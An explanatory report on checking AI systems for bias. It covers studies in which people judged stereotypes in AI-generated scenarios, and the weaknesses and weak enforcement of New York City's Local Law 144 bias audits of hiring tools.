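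Some participants noticed implications that measuring the gap between groups would miss. In a scenario about a fishing tournament, one objected that the AI made Native Americans seem less sociable than Hispanic people. Others accepted stereotypes because they found them believable. In another scenario, the AI made women more likely than men to set off a siren when a stranger visited. One participant complained that this portrayed women as scared, while another thought the behaviour fitted. In one case, every non-binary character refused a preprinted name tag, but participants ranked that case 276th of 306.

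In the study by Jackson and colleagues, 110 people assessed descriptions of 13 government systems. Their views of which systems were riskier matched experts' ratings of severity. However, they did not always treat a bias they noticed as a priority for the system's design. They had no outputs to test, so they could not have found a fault that experts had missed.

These results suggest asking affected people where to look for bias, then testing their suspicions on enough cases to rule out chance. If only a few members of a group report a problem, the other participants could easily outvote them.

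### Compulsory audits in New York

New York City was the first place to make companies publish bias audits of commercial AI products, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit every year, post a summary and notify candidates. The audit must report impact ratios, which compare rates between groups, by sex and by race or ethnicity. For tools that score applicants, a group's rate is the share of its members who score above the median.

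The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. So an outsider can't tell whether a company that has posted no audit is breaking the law.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for these documents and found 116 audits in 44 reports. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The researchers looked separately at ratios by sex, by race and by combinations of the two, and none of the low ratios came from comparing men with women alone.

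Many of the published ratios are hard to trust. The law lets an employer rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool, so an audit may include few or none of that employer's own applicants. Auditors can also use invented test data when they have too few real decisions. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results couldn't show how the tool treats people.

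In addition, 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.90, and another 50 applicants did not give their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it selected 45 of 150 women, or 30%, and the ratio is 0.60. If the tool selected them, the ratio is 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They consider such extreme assumptions unlikely. When they assumed that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others, the share of ratios below 0.8 fell to 28%.

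The city did little to enforce the law. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed the law's first two years and called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city department checked the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city hotline never reached it. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, yet Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote.

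The law has at least produced figures that employers would otherwise have kept private. It is unknown whether it has made hiring fairer, because neither Gerchick and colleagues, who studied the documents, nor the Comptroller, who studied enforcement, measured that.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff, a data analysis unit and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

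Job applicants can look for an audit on the employment pages of a company's website. They can check whether it used data from real applicants, whether those people applied to that company, and how many had no recorded race or sex. If the audit leaves out these details, a high impact ratio means little. A low ratio is a good reason to ask the employer what it has done about the gap.
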